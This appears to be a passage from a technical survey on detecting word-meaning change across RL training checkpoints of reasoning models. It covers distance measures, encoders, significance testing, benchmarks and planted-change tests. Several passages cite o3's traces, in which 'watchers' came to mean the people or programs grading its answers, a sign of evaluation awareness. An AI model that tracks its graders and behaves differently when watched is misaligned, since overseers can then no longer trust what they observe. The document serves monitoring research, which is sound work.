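Extra clusters are harmless if they split each sense in the same proportions at both checkpoints, but they can inflate JSD if they reflect a difference in style. Suppose the late model writes more tersely, and the algorithm puts wordy and terse uses of the match sense in separate clusters. The shares for wordy match uses, terse match uses and the other sense are then 90%, 0% and 10% at the base model and 0%, 40% and 60% later. JSD rises from 0.21 to 0.79, although the change in senses is the same.

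Very small clusters also add noise. A cluster with one use belongs to only one checkpoint, so it adds $1/(2n)$ bits to JSD when each checkpoint has $n$ uses. With 30 uses per checkpoint, ten such clusters add 0.17 bits, nearly as much as the real change in "score".

It would therefore be sensible to report JSD for several values of $K$ and to distrust a high score that appears for only one of them. Pooling the uses from all checkpoints and clustering them once keeps the clusters the same across checkpoints. Periti and Tahmasebi found that cluster-based measures ranked words less accurately than PRT and APD, but only clusters show which uses of a word became more or less common.

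### Encoders trained to compare meanings

BERT learned to predict missing words, so its vectors reflect whatever helps predict them, including grammar and topic. Two uses of "score" in the same sense can be far apart because one is about football and the other about chess. When Giulianelli and colleagues compared BERT's similarities with human ratings of pairs of uses, they found a significant correlation for only 10 of 16 words.

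XL-LEXEME, the encoder that Cassotti and colleagues built, learned from a more relevant task. Each training example is a pair of sentences containing the same word, with a label for whether the word has the same meaning in both. Markers before and after the word show the model which one to compare. If $\delta$ is the cosine distance between the two vectors, and $y$ is 1 for the same meaning and 0 for different meanings, training minimises

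$$\ell=\tfrac12\left[y\,\delta^2+(1-y)\max(0,\,0.5-\delta)^2\right]$$

The loss penalises a pair with the same meaning for any distance between the two uses. At a distance of 0.3, for example, the loss is 0.045. It penalises a pair with different meanings only if the distance is less than 0.5, so the loss is 0.02 at a distance of 0.3 and zero at 0.6.

This suits change detection because the training pairs include sentences on different topics in which the word means the same thing. The model has to learn to ignore differences in topic, which cause many false alarms. The distance can also be read roughly as a judgment about whether two uses share a meaning. *A Semantic Distance Metric Learning approach for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2024) treats the meaning as the same if the distance is under 0.5. By that rule, XL-LEXEME was right about 58% to 78% of the time, depending on the test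 set. Single judgments are therefore unreliable, and averaging over many pairs is better.

XL-LEXEME encodes each sentence separately, whereas a cross-encoder takes two sentences at once and outputs a judgment. To compare two checkpoints with 300 uses each, a cross-encoder would have to process 90,000 pairs, while XL-LEXEME processes 600 sentences and compares their vectors. Cassotti and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy from encoding the sentences separately.

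XL-LEXEME's vector also differs from BERT's in step 4 of the pipeline because it combines the vectors of all the tokens in the marked text, not just those of the target word. The version that Cassotti and colleagues released produces a vector of 1,024 numbers.

XL-LEXEME covers many languages, but this may be unnecessary for English traces. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) reports that an encoder trained only on English pairs did about as well on English words, with a correlation of 0.772 compared with 0.757 for XL-LEXEME.

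The training has one serious drawback for traces. "Watchers" may have changed only in reference, and an encoder trained to recognise shared senses should place its early and late uses close together, which would hide the change. A general encoder such as BERT keeps more of the surrounding context and may separate them. Nobody seems to have tested this on traces, but running both encoders would be informative. If a word scores high with BERT and low with XL-LEXEME, its topic or reference has probably changed, but not its sense.

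### Matching each use to its closest counterpart

In February 2026, Goworek and Dubossarsky proposed two further measures. Their concern was that PRT and APD average over all uses, so a new sense found in only a few of them has little effect. Average minimum distance (AMD) looks for the closest match to each use at the other checkpoint:

$$\mathrm{AMD}(A\to B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}d(a,b)$$

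The full score is the average of AMD($A\to B$) and AMD($B\to A$), but each direction is also useful separately. The word has probably gained a use if late uses have no close match among the early ones, and has probably lost one if early uses have no close match among the late ones. In historical English, Goworek and Dubossarsky found that "record" and "graft" had mainly gained uses, while "plane" and "head" had mainly lost them.

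Matching can make a rare new sense easier to detect, as an invented example shows. Suppose two uses in the same sense are 0.3 apart on average, but the closest match for any use is only 0.1 away. A new sense then appears in 10% of late uses, at a distance of about 1 from all earlier uses. APD rises by less than a quarter, from 0.30 to 0.37, while AMD from late to early nearly doubles, from 0.10 to 0.19.

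However, AMD can miss a change in which sense is most common. In the "score" example, the grade sense already made up 10% of the early uses, so each late use has an identical early use and AMD is 0, although the main sense has changed. AMD would also miss the change in "watchers" if a few early uses already referred to graders, since all the late uses could match those few. Matches do concentrate like this in Goworek and Dubossarsky's data, where the most frequently matched use was the closest match for about 27% of the uses in the other set, on average.

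Symmetric average minimum distance (SAMD) prevents this by pairing each use only once. It takes equal numbers of uses from both checkpoints, pairs the two closest, removes them, and repeats until none are left. The score is the average distance within pairs. With 100 uses of "score" from each checkpoint, 40 pairs share the match sense and 10 share the grade sense. The other 50 early uses, all in the match sense, are paired with 50 late uses in the grade sense, so SAMD is 0.5. For the stable 50/50 word, it is 0.

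AMD doesn't require the same number of uses from each checkpoint, but using equal numbers is probably wise. The more early uses there are, the closer the best match for a late use is likely to be. If "watchers" appears 30 times early and 300 times late, many late uses will lack a close match just because there are so few early ones.

The new measures helped most with general encoders, which are multilingual models without special training. For these, AMD and SAMD had average correlations of about 0.40 with human rankings, compared with about 0.35 for APD and PRT. SAMD also did better than APD and PRT with XL-LEXEME. The gap widened when Goworek and Dubossarsky shortened the vectors, for example with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which a word's uses vary most. Their best result for XL-LEXEME was a correlation of 0.694, using SAMD with PCA, compared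 with 0.635 for APD on full vectors.

PRT had almost no correlation with human rankings after PCA. Goworek and Dubossarsky leave the cause open, but it is likely that standard PCA first subtracts the average of all the pooled uses. The early and late averages then point in exactly opposite directions, so their cosine distance is 2 for every word, whether it changed or not. Any other step that centres each word's pooled vectors would have the same effect, including the standardising that Giulianelli and colleagues do before clustering. PRT should therefore be computed on vectors that haven't been centred in this way.

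AMD also worked well in a space built from definitions. Goworek and Dubossarsky had a language model write dictionary definitions for each word, then described each use by its distance from every definition. For traces, researchers could add definitions that no dictionary contains, such as "watchers: the people or programs that grade this answer", but this only works for meanings they already suspect.

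All of these tests used prepared lists of words, whereas comparing checkpoints requires an open search through the whole vocabulary. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that their measures may suit such searches, but they have not tested this.

### Which measure to use

The simplified two-sense space shows how the measures respond to different changes. The percentages are the shares of the old and new senses, and APD is the corrected version. The last column is the entropy of the late shares minus that of the early ones, scaled to a maximum of 1. Giulianelli and colleagues use this entropy difference to detect broadening.

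| Change | PRT | APD | JSD | AMD, late to early | SAMD | Entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New minority sense: 100/0 to 90/10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Shift of the main sense: 90/10 to 10/90 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Broadening: 100/0 to 50/50 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

AMD from late to early uses is the best choice for detecting a new minority sense that was absent before. SAMD is safer if a few early uses may already have had that sense. JSD can also find a minority sense if the clustering gives it its own group. PRT and corrected APD barely respond to a new minority sense.

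For a shift of the main sense, PRT and corrected APD both work well and need no clustering. AMD can miss the shift completely.

Broadening is the hardest kind of change to identify from a single score. The entropy difference is positive when uses become more varied and negative when they narrow, but it depends on how the uses are clustered. Comparing APD within the late checkpoint to APD within the early one gives similar information without clustering. PRT can miss broadening entirely. Suppose all early uses point in one direction, and in the late checkpoint a third keep that direction, a third turn 60 degrees one way, and a third turn 60 degrees the other. The average of the late uses still points in the old direction, so PRT is 0, while uncorrected APD has risen from 0 to 0.33.

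To search a whole vocabulary, it is reasonable to rank the words by corrected APD and again by SAMD, then take the top of both lists. OpenAI's four words were rare at first and may already have had a few uses outside the story, so SAMD suits them better than AMD. Clustering can wait until the list is short enough for someone to check by hand whether the groups make sense.

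## Telling a change of meaning from noise and confounds

A change score above zero does not show that a word changed its meaning. Two random samples of a word's uses differ a little even if both come from the same checkpoint, and the fewer the uses, the larger the difference. For PRT, the distance between a word's average early and late vectors, a rough formula gives the size of this noise. If two uses from the same checkpoint are $s$ apart on average, and the samples contain $n_A$ and $n_B$ independent uses, a word that has not changed will score about

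$$\frac{s}{2(1-s)}\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)$$

With $s$ at 0.3 and 30 uses per checkpoint, the noise is 0.014. In the simplified two-sense space of the last section, a new sense in 10% of the late uses gave a PRT of only 0.006, so this noise would hide it. With 300 uses per checkpoint, the noise falls to 0.0014.

JSD, which compares the shares of usage clusters, has the same problem. With $k$ clusters and $n$ uses per checkpoint, an unchanged word scores about $(k-1)/(4n\ln 2)$ bits. Five clusters and 30 uses give 0.048, close to the 0.05 that Kou and colleagues found for "wait". "Wait" is common enough that its score is well above the noise, but the same score for a rare word would not be evidence of change. Corrected APD is better in that it averages zero for an unchanged word, but with few uses, any single score can still be well above or below zero.

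### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the score a word gets when nothing has changed. Researchers can measure it by splitting one checkpoint's text in half:

1. For each problem, put half of the checkpoint's traces in one group and half in the other, at random.
2. Compute the word's change score between the groups, using the same encoder and measure as in the real comparison.
3. Repeat a few hundred times with new splits, and record the average and the 95th percentile.
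4. Do the same for the other checkpoint, and use the higher floor.
5. Compute the real score on samples as small as the halves, and compare it with the floor.

Splitting within each problem gives both halves the same problems, just as the two checkpoints have the same problems. If the halves contained different problems, differences in subject would raise the floor. The last step is needed because each half has only half the uses, which doubles the noise.

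Each word needs its own noise floor, because the floor depends on how often the word appears. If "watchers" were a hundred times rarer than "wait", its floor would be much higher than the 0.002 for "wait".

### The permutation test

A permutation test goes further and estimates how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the real one. Liu, Medlar and Głowacka (2021), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*, applied it to single words as follows:

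1. Compute the word's change score between the two periods.
2. Pool the uses from both periods.
3. Shuffle the period labels, keeping the number of early and late labels the same.
4. Recompute the score with the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one.

If people used the word the same way in both periods, the period labels would be arbitrary, and the real score would be similar to a typical score from shuffled labels. "Shovel" appeared 5 times in the early posts of the Liverpool forum and 35 times in the late ones, and the distance between its average vectors for the two periods was 0.104. The distance was at least that large in 2.12% of shuffles, so the p-value is 0.0212. The test accounts for the small early sample because every shuffle also has one group of only five uses.

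### Keeping each problem together

Liu and colleagues shuffled individual uses of a word as if they were independent, but uses in the same reasoning trace are not. If a model uses "the watcher" early in a trace to mean a character in the problem, it may use the word 20 more times in that sense. All 20 uses have the same label in the real data, but shuffling them one by one spreads them over both groups. This makes the shuffled scores too low, so the real score looks more unusual than it is.

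Treating every use of a word as independent can make an interval much too narrow, as Kou and colleagues' figures for OLMo-3.1 32B show. Before RL, the model wrote "wait" 4.52 times per 1,000 tokens. Treating every use as independent gives a 95% interval of 4.46 to 4.58, while resampling whole problems gives 4.5 plus or minus 0.3, which is about five times as wide. For estimating this rate, the sample was therefore only as informative as one with about a twenty-fifth as many uses, all independent. Intervals for meaning scores are probably too narrow for the same reason, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

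The remedy is to shuffle by problem. Each problem has an independent 50% chance of having the early and late labels swapped on all its traces. Shuffling this way limits how small a p-value can get. A word that occurs in $m$ problems has $2^m$ possible labellings, but swapping every label leaves the score unchanged, so there are at most $2^{m-1}$ different scores. A word found in five problems therefore can't get a p-value below 1/16, or 0.0625, however often it appears in them.

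Swapping whole problems can also make a word appear to have changed its meaning just because it became more frequent. If "watchers" has 30 early uses and 300 late ones, each group has about 165 after shuffling. By the formula above, the real comparison then contains about three times as much noise as the shuffled ones. To prevent this, researchers can keep the same number of uses from both checkpoints for each problem before shuffling, but they lose every problem in which only one checkpoint used the word.

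Kou and colleagues use a cluster bootstrap to put an interval around a score. They draw problems at random with replacement, take all the traces for each drawn problem from every checkpoint, and recompute the score. They usually repeat this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the recomputed scores form the interval. For a change score, this interval should be compared with the noise floor. Comparing it with zero would make almost every word look changed, because a distance is rarely zero and resampling adds its own noise.

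### Testing thousands of words

Testing a whole vocabulary for changes in meaning produces many false alarms. If researchers test 5,000 unchanged words at a significance threshold of 0.05, they should expect to flag about 250 as changed.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/5,000, or 0.00001. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it takes a lot of computation. With $N$ random shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is $1/N$, so each word needs at least about 100,000 shuffles, or 500 million for the whole vocabulary. Each word must also occur in at least 18 problems, because 17 problems allow only 65,536 different scores.

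Liu and colleagues save computation by starting with 1,000 shuffles per word. They increase this to 10,000 if the p-value is below 0.05, and to 100,000 if it is then below 0.005. For 5,000 unchanged words, that takes about 10 million shuffles instead of 500 million.

They also use a less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate: the expected share of flagged words that are false alarms. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

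$$P_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and then flags the first $k$ words. With 5,000 words and $\alpha$ at 0.05, the 40th word passes if its p-value is at most 0.0004. About two of the 40 flagged words would then be false alarms. Someone who plans to read the uses of every flagged word can easily tolerate two bad entries, so this correction suits a search through reasoning traces better than Bonferroni does.

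"Shovel" passed the test on its own, with a p-value of 0.0212, but failed after this correction. Liu and colleagues tested 97 words, and the adjusted p-value rose to 0.0605, which is what the procedure gives for the 34th smallest p-value of 97 (0.0212 × 97/34). They conclude that random variation explains the word's score and that the metaphor about shovelling coal is not needed. That conclusion is too strong, because forum members judged that the word had changed, even though five early uses may be too few to rule out chance.

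With the correction, a large search produced few false alarms. Liu and colleagues created ten pairs of corpora with a shared vocabulary of about 31,000 words, and gave 500 words in each pair an artificial new meaning. The procedure flagged 177 to 189 words per pair. Among the top 177, at least 96% were correct, compared with at least 86% when they instead filtered words by a minimum count, which they had tuned using the answers. The procedure also missed over 60% of the altered words, so a word it doesn't flag may still have changed. Some of the altered words, though, had gained only a single new use.

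Benjamini-Hochberg assumes independent tests, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that word usage breaks this assumption. In traces, "reward" and "score" often appear in the same sentence, so an odd batch of traces would affect both. A reasonable check is to shuffle the labels by problem for all words at once, rerun the entire search, and count the flagged words. If the real search flags 60 words and the shuffled searches flag 6 on average, about a tenth of the real list is probably noise.

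### Two laws that also held when nothing changed

Noise can also create patterns across a whole vocabulary. Hamilton and colleagues used their aligned embeddings to propose two laws of semantic change. By the law of conformity, frequent words change more slowly. By the law of innovation, words with more senses change faster than other words of the same frequency. They combined the two as

$$\Delta(w)\propto f(w)^{\beta_f}\,d(w)^{\beta_d}$$

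where $\Delta$ is the rate of change, $f$ is the word's frequency, and $d$ measures how varied its contexts are, as a substitute for counting its senses. Across four languages, $\beta_f$ was between −1.24 and −0.30, and $\beta_d$ was between 0.08 and 0.53.

Hamilton and colleagues knew that sampling noise could produce the same pattern as the first law, because a rare word's vector is less stable and so can appear to change more. To limit this, they used only words with more than 500 uses in both decades, and initialized each decade's SGNS vectors with those from the previous decade.

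Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested whether the laws would also appear in text where no word could have changed meaning. They took English fiction from 1900 to 1999 and shuffled it so that every "decade" contained text from all ten. For a second control, they drew 30 random samples from 1999 alone. A law about real change should disappear, or at least become much weaker, in both controls.

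The correlation between frequency and change, which the law of conformity describes, was almost the same in the real decades (−0.748) as in the shuffled ones (−0.747). It also appeared in the samples from 1999, where its size depended on the type of vector: −0.915 for raw counts, −0.295 for PPMI, and −0.793 for PPMI compressed to 300 dimensions. Compression strengthened the correlation because it distorted rare words more than common ones.

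The evidence for the law of innovation was not much stronger. Frequency and variety of contexts together explained 68% of the variation in change scores for the real decades, but they also explained 60% for the shuffled ones. Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that the effects may be real but are far smaller than Hamilton and colleagues claimed. Their main analysis used compressed PPMI vectors, so it did not exactly repeat the original, but they report similar results for SGNS in the single-year test.

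In the 2020 competition, Schlechtweg and colleagues found almost no correlation between a word's frequency and how much annotators thought its meaning had changed (−0.02 to −0.13 across four languages). A word's number of senses correlated strongly with change in English, German and Swedish (0.72 to 0.75). Neither result is conclusive. The organisers had deliberately balanced their words for frequency, which may have weakened the first correlation. The second may be partly built into the measure, because if a word has only one sense throughout, the proportions of its senses can't shift.

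RL makes this artefact more serious because it can multiply a word's frequency within one run, as it did for "wait". Suppose a word appears 30 times at the starting checkpoint, and its count at later checkpoints grows from 30 to 300. With $s$ at 0.3, the noise in its PRT falls from 0.014 to 0.008. The word would seem to be moving back towards its old meaning when it had only become more common. Ranking the vocabulary by raw PRT would also favour rare words. A useful check is to plot score against frequency twice, once with the real checkpoint labels and once with shuffled ones. If the two plots look alike, most of the ranking is noise.

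### Other explanations for a high score

Permutation tests rule out chance but not other causes. In the Liverpool data, Liu and colleagues' corrected test flagged 30 words, but forum members had seen no change of meaning in five of them (17%). The procedure was supposed to keep false alarms to about 5%. A word's contexts can differ reliably between two periods while its meaning stays the same, and this can happen in reasoning traces for several reasons.

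One confound is that the later checkpoint solves more problems. RL-Zero's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 52% to 85%, so its later traces contain far more correct solutions. If a model uses "check" one way when it is making no progress and another way when it is confirming an answer, the mix of uses will shift even if neither use changes. A sign of this confound is that the change score drops when both sets of traces come only from problems that both checkpoints solved. Kou and colleagues used a similar rule to choose traces to read side by side, taking the first problem that the base, step 700 and final checkpoints all solved. The drawback is that such problems are easier than average.

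Longer traces distort counts, so Kou and colleagues calculated the rate of "wait" per response, per thousand words and per thousand tokens. The checkpoints ranked in the same order on all three measures. Rates don't correct for length when comparing meanings, because longer traces also contain more second attempts and final checks. If nearly all the apparently new uses come after the point where traces from early checkpoints end, length is the likely explanation. Comparing only uses from the same range of positions removes this effect of length.

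Repetition loops are easier to recognise because they produce a tight cluster of nearly identical uses from one or two traces. In the small model that Kou and colleagues fine-tuned to write "wait", 15% to 20% of responses looped, depending on the length limit. If a word has 300 ordinary uses and one looping trace adds 200 more, the loop makes up 40% of the uses in the word's average vector. A cap of three uses per trace would reduce that share to about 1%.

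A change in spelling or punctuation, such as "wait" losing its comma, can also look like a change in meaning. If this is inflating the score, the score will fall when researchers compare only uses with the same spelling and punctuation. They can also measure the effect by deleting the comma from the starting checkpoint's uses and encoding them again. The model wrote these sentences before RL, so any distance between the original and edited versions comes from the comma alone.

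A change of topic is the hardest of these to separate from a change of sense. One of Hamilton and colleagues' methods ranked "male" among the ten most changed words in twentieth-century fiction, but they judged that its meaning was the same and that writers had begun to use it in discussions of gender equality. Giving every checkpoint the same problems helps, but a model can still bring up a new subject, such as who will grade its answer to a geometry question. One sign of a new subject is that many of its words score high together. Comparing a word's uses within each problem removes part of the effect. For the rest, someone has to read early and late uses side by side, preferably without knowing which checkpoint each came from.

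### Control runs and control words

Some explanations can't be tested just by selecting traces differently. For example, the rate of "wait" barely changed in the supervised-only control run, from 5.1 to 4.8 per thousand tokens, so supervised training on the same base does not explain the word's rise in RL-Zero.

A second RL run with a different training seed shows whether a change comes from the training method or is specific to one run. Each public OLMo-3 series comes from one run, so Kou and colleagues' intervals for them cover variation between samples of text but not variation between training runs, which repeated sampling from a single run can't measure. Separate runs drift in different directions, so a change in "watchers" that appears in only one run may still be real, but the number of words well above their noise floors should be similar in both runs.

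Comparing equal numbers of uses from each checkpoint matters for the entropy of a word's usage as well as for distances. Small samples make a word look less varied than it is, so a word that became more common could appear to broaden in meaning. When Kou and colleagues calculated entropies, they drew the same number of occurrences from every checkpoint and averaged over 100 draws.

Control words provide a check on noise and confounds together. For each changed word in the 2020 competition, Schlechtweg and colleagues chose a stable word with the same part of speech and a similar change in frequency. They had checked samples of 50 uses per period for differences in meaning. For a word like "watchers", suitable controls would be plural nouns that also went from rare to fairly common during RL. If "watchers" scores no higher than most of them, its score is weak evidence that its meaning changed.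 Someone still has to read uses of the control words first, because RL may have changed their meanings too.

### Reading a series of checkpoints

Scores from several checkpoints can show when a word changed, but they require more tests. Comparing eight later checkpoints with the start for 5,000 unchanged words would give about 2,000 false alarms at a significance threshold of 0.05. Kou and colleagues avoid this by calculating one Spearman correlation for the whole series instead of testing each checkpoint. The correlation measures how consistently a value rises or falls with the training step.

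A steady trend gives a correlation near 1 or −1, however small the change is. In the supervised run, the share of "wait" without a comma had a correlation of 0.8 with the training step but rose only from 4.0% to 4.3%. With few checkpoints, a steady trend can also appear by chance. Four values in random order will all rise or all fall one time in 12, and five will do so one time in 60.

The scores in a series are not independent either, because they all use the same sample from the starting checkpoint. If that sample is unusual, every score will be too high, and the word will seem to have changed at the start of training. Scoring a second sample from the starting checkpoint against the first, and plotting the result with the other scores, would reveal this.

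A large, sudden change can correlate only weakly with the training step. In RL-Zero, the share of "wait" with a comma fell by more than 50 percentage points, mostly between steps 1000 and 1900, but its correlation with the training step was only −0.33. To look for a sudden change, researchers can find the point where the average scores before and after differ most, then shuffle the order of the checkpoints and see how often chance gives a difference as large. If the last four of eight checkpoints all score much higher than the first four, chance would put those four last in one ordering out of 70. That is useful evidence for a word already on the list, but far too weak for searching 5,000 words.

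Reversals need the most caution, since a single noisy checkpoint can look like one. The rate of "wait" in RL-Zero fell from 17.0 at step 1900 to 12.4 at the final checkpoint. If the rate at step 1900 varies as much between sampling seeds as the final rate does, the fall is only about two standard deviations, so more samples from both checkpoints would help show whether it is real. For a meaning score, comparing the final checkpoint directly with the peak also helps, because a word that has gone back to its old use should be close to the start and far from the peak.

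## How accurate the detectors are, and how to test them on planted changes

Ruling out noise and confounds still leaves open how many real changes a detector misses, and how well it ranks the ones it finds. Measuring this takes words whose changes are already known. For historical text, the most influential test set is SemEval-2020 Task 1, the shared competition mentioned in earlier sections. Schlechtweg and colleagues gave 33 teams two bodies of text in each of four languages, with a list of words to judge:

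| | Earlier text | Later text | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1810–1860 | 1960–2010 | 37 |
| German | 1800–1899 | 1946–1990 | 48 |
| Latin | 200 BC to the start of the Christian era | Christian era to AD 2000 | 40 |
| Swedish | 1790–1830 | 1895–1903 | 31 |

### From human judgments to labels

For the three modern languages, the organisers drew up to 100 uses of each word from each period and mixed them. Native speakers then read pairs of uses and rated how closely related the word's meanings were in the two. The ratings form a graph in which each use is a point and each rated pair is a link, positive if the meanings are related and negative if they aren't. An algorithm looks for the grouping with the fewest positive links between groups and negative links within them, giving strong ratings more weight. Each group counts as one sense.

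The labels are based on counts of each sense's uses in each period. A word counts as changed if some sense has at most two sampled uses in one period and at least five in the other. Its degree of change is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two periods' distributions of uses across senses.

Two of the words show how these labels can disagree. The senses of Swedish *ledning* went from 58, 0, 4 and 0 uses to 52, 14, 5 and 1. The second sense is new, so the binary label is "change", but the distance is only 0.34. The two main senses of German *Eintagsfliege* (a mayfly, or something short-lived) went from 12 and 45 uses to 85 and 6. Both senses exist in both periods, so the binary label is "no change", but the distance is 0.66.

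Latin has no native speakers, so trained readers, one per word, compared each use with dictionary definitions instead. In total, the organisers collected about 100,000 judgments, which took roughly 1,000 hours.

### Why static vectors won in 2020

The best system answered the binary question correctly 68.7% of the time on average. Always answering "no change" would have scored 57.6%. On the ranking, the best system's average Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.527, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A simple baseline that compared co-occurrence counts reached 0.144.

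The leading systems on both questions used static vectors. The best contextual systems reached 63.7% and 0.374. This surprised the organisers, because only contextual vectors separate a word's senses. They suggest the technique was too new for anyone to know which layers to use or whether to cluster. The encoders' pretraining may also have hidden real changes. The competition's texts didn't suit these encoders either. For copyright reasons, the organisers had reduced every word to its dictionary form and shuffled the sentences, which removed the wider context.

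Kutuzov and Giulianelli showed how much scores depend on the choice of measure. Their official entry scored 0.370. After the deadline they reached 0.618, well above the winner, by using average pairwise distance (APD) for English and Swedish and prototype distance (PRT) for German and Latin. With the same kind of encoder, APD scored 0.605 on English and PRT only 0.254, while on German PRT scored 0.740 and APD 0.560. But they could pick the right measure for each language only because they had seen the answers, and nobody has such answers for a model's checkpoints.

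In tests on five word lists (the competition's four and another English one), APD worked best on those where the typical word had changed little. Most of a model's vocabulary probably changes little during RL, so this is a reason to use APD, but a weak one, because five lists are few and the pattern has no agreed explanation.

### Accuracy since then

Contextual systems already dominated a competition on Russian in 2021. In 2024, Periti and Tahmasebi compared encoders and measures under equal conditions in eight languages. These are their average correlations, weighted by the number of words in each test set:

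| | APD | PRT | Clusters compared by JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.449 | 0.406 | 0.179 |
| XL-LEXEME | 0.751 | 0.693 | 0.223 |

The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice between APD and PRT. XL-LEXEME, the encoder trained to classify whether two uses of a word share a meaning, reached 0.886 on English with APD. These figures may somewhat overstate accuracy, because the detectors ran only on the uses that the annotators had rated to produce the labels.

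Periti and Tahmasebi also had GPT-4 rate pairs of English word uses, then turned its ratings into change scores using the same procedure as for the human ratings. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.818 with the human ranking, compared with 0.801 for XL-LEXEME under the same procedure. They judged that the small improvement didn't justify GPT-4's cost, which had kept them from testing it on other languages.

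Both models were much worse at grouping a word's uses by sense. GPT-4 scored 0.340 and XL-LEXEME 0.273, where 1 means the same groups as the annotators' and 0 means no better than chance. A detector can therefore correctly flag a word as changed while grouping its uses incorrectly.

Progress since 2024 has been modest. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's February 2026 tests, which covered seven languages, XL-LEXEME averaged 0.694 with SAMD and 0.635 with APD, while general multilingual encoders reached 0.526 at best. The APD average isn't directly comparable with Periti and Tahmasebi's 0.751 because the two cover different test sets. Leaving out Russian and weighting the remaining test sets equally lowers Periti and Tahmasebi's figure to 0.68.

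For English alone, *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) lists published results of 0.774 for a system based on learned distances and 0.757 for XL-LEXEME. Its own method, which translates BERT's vectors into more interpretable features, scored 0.667. Easily explained methods can be much less accurate. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026) compares the words that fill each grammatical slot around the target and averages 0.239.

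The best detectors now rank historical words quite well by how much their meaning changed, but small differences in score don't reliably show which detector is better. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) calculate that a correlation of 0.5 on 37 words has a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.71. By the same calculation, XL-LEXEME's 0.757 has an interval of 0.57 to 0.87, so its rival's 0.774 doesn't show that the rival is better.

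Some of the labels are also doubtful. The German data labels *Seminar* as unchanged, although Phan-Tat and colleagues found strong evidence that its meaning shifted from a university department to a course. A system that detects this shift loses marks. The English data treats "land" as a noun in a sentence about sailing round an island "without landing". Phan-Tat and colleagues also counted 212 words garbled by scanning in the first 100 lines of the older Swedish text.

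### Why these scores may not carry over

The competition's word lists make the task easier than searching a whole vocabulary. About 43% of the 37 English words had gained or lost a sense. Suppose a detector finds 80% of changed words and wrongly flags 5% of stable ones. On that list, it would flag about 13 changed words and one stable one. In a vocabulary of 5,000 words of which 20 had changed, it would flag 16 changed words and about 249 stable ones. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, argue that small curated lists cannot show how well a method discovers changed words.

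The kind of change also differs. A word can acquire an entirely new sense over a century and a half, but over a few thousand training steps it may only come to refer to something else, as "watchers" did in o3's traces. An annotator would probably rate watchers in a crowd and watchers who grade an answer as closely related, so the word would count as stable in the benchmark. Detectors would then score better by ignoring the shift that a reader of traces wants to find, so an encoder with a higher score could be worse at finding it.

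Part of APD's lead may also come from the word lists. APD tends to give higher scores to words with several senses, and in three of the four languages those words also tended to have higher change labels. APD would therefore do fairly well on such a list even if it detected no change. There is no reason to expect the same correlation in mathematical traces.

Most encoders were trained on books and web pages, while traces are full of formulas, code and half-finished sentences. Encoders may do badly on such unfamiliar text. XL-LEXEME with APD scored over 0.8 on English, German and Swedish but only 0.231 on Latin, though Periti and Tahmasebi suspect that the low score is partly due to the Latin labels. Traces are easier to work with in other respects, because they contain no scanning errors and researchers can collect as many as they need on the same problems.

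An encoder trained on human text may miss a meaning that only the model uses. Suppose a model starts writing "carry" to mean "abandon", as in "Carry this, try induction." An encoder builds the vector for "carry" partly from the surrounding words and partly from the word's meaning in ordinary text. If the surrounding words fit both meanings, the vector will stay close to the ordinary one. *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (2024) leaves out the older half of the historical data because of a related problem, which is that words in it may have meanings the encoders never learned. In reasoning traces, words from later checkpoints may have such meanings.

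Only a test on reasoning traces can show how much these differences matter. Nobody seems to have published a labelled set of words whose meanings changed in such traces. At the competition's rate, labelling 40 words would take about 260 hours. It's also unclear who could do it, because the Latin readers had dictionaries and readers of traces would not. Theory doesn't supply the labels either. Sullivan and Koller model an RL run as a series of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls, but this doesn't specify which words drift or when.

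### A test with planted changes

The alternative is to change a word's meaning on purpose and see whether the detector notices. The simplest way is to exchange two words in part of the later checkpoint's text. For example, if "minutes" replaces "marbles" in some traces, those traces will contain a bag of 12 minutes. The design below is a reasonable one for checkpoints, though nobody appears to have run it:

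1. Choose pairs of words with the same grammatical form and similar frequency at both checkpoints. Both words should score near their noise floors, so that neither has changed much already.
2. Draw 30 uses of each word from each checkpoint. Do the same with 300 uses.
3. In the later sample, exchange the two words in 0%, 5%, 20% or 50% of their uses. Pick whole traces where possible, since a model that has changed a word's meaning will probably use the new meaning throughout a trace.
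4. Encode the edited text again and run the whole detector, including its significance test and correction for multiple words.
5. Record how often it flags the edited words. The flags at 0% are false alarms.

Exchanging the words in both directions keeps their frequencies steady. If "minutes" replaced 60 of the 300 uses of "marbles" but "marbles" replaced no uses of "minutes", "minutes" would rise to 360 uses, and only 17% of them would be planted. A detector might then react to the increase in frequency.

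A rough calculation shows what to expect. It takes the two words' meanings to be either at right angles, as for an unrelated pair, or 0.2 apart, as for a close pair such as "minutes" and "hours". The last two columns give the PRT that the planted uses alone would produce:

| Share exchanged | Planted uses out of 30 | Planted uses out of 300 | PRT, unrelated pair | PRT, close pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
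| 5% | 1 or 2 | 15 | 0.0014 | 0.0005 |
| 20% | 6 | 60 | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| 50% | 15 | 150 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

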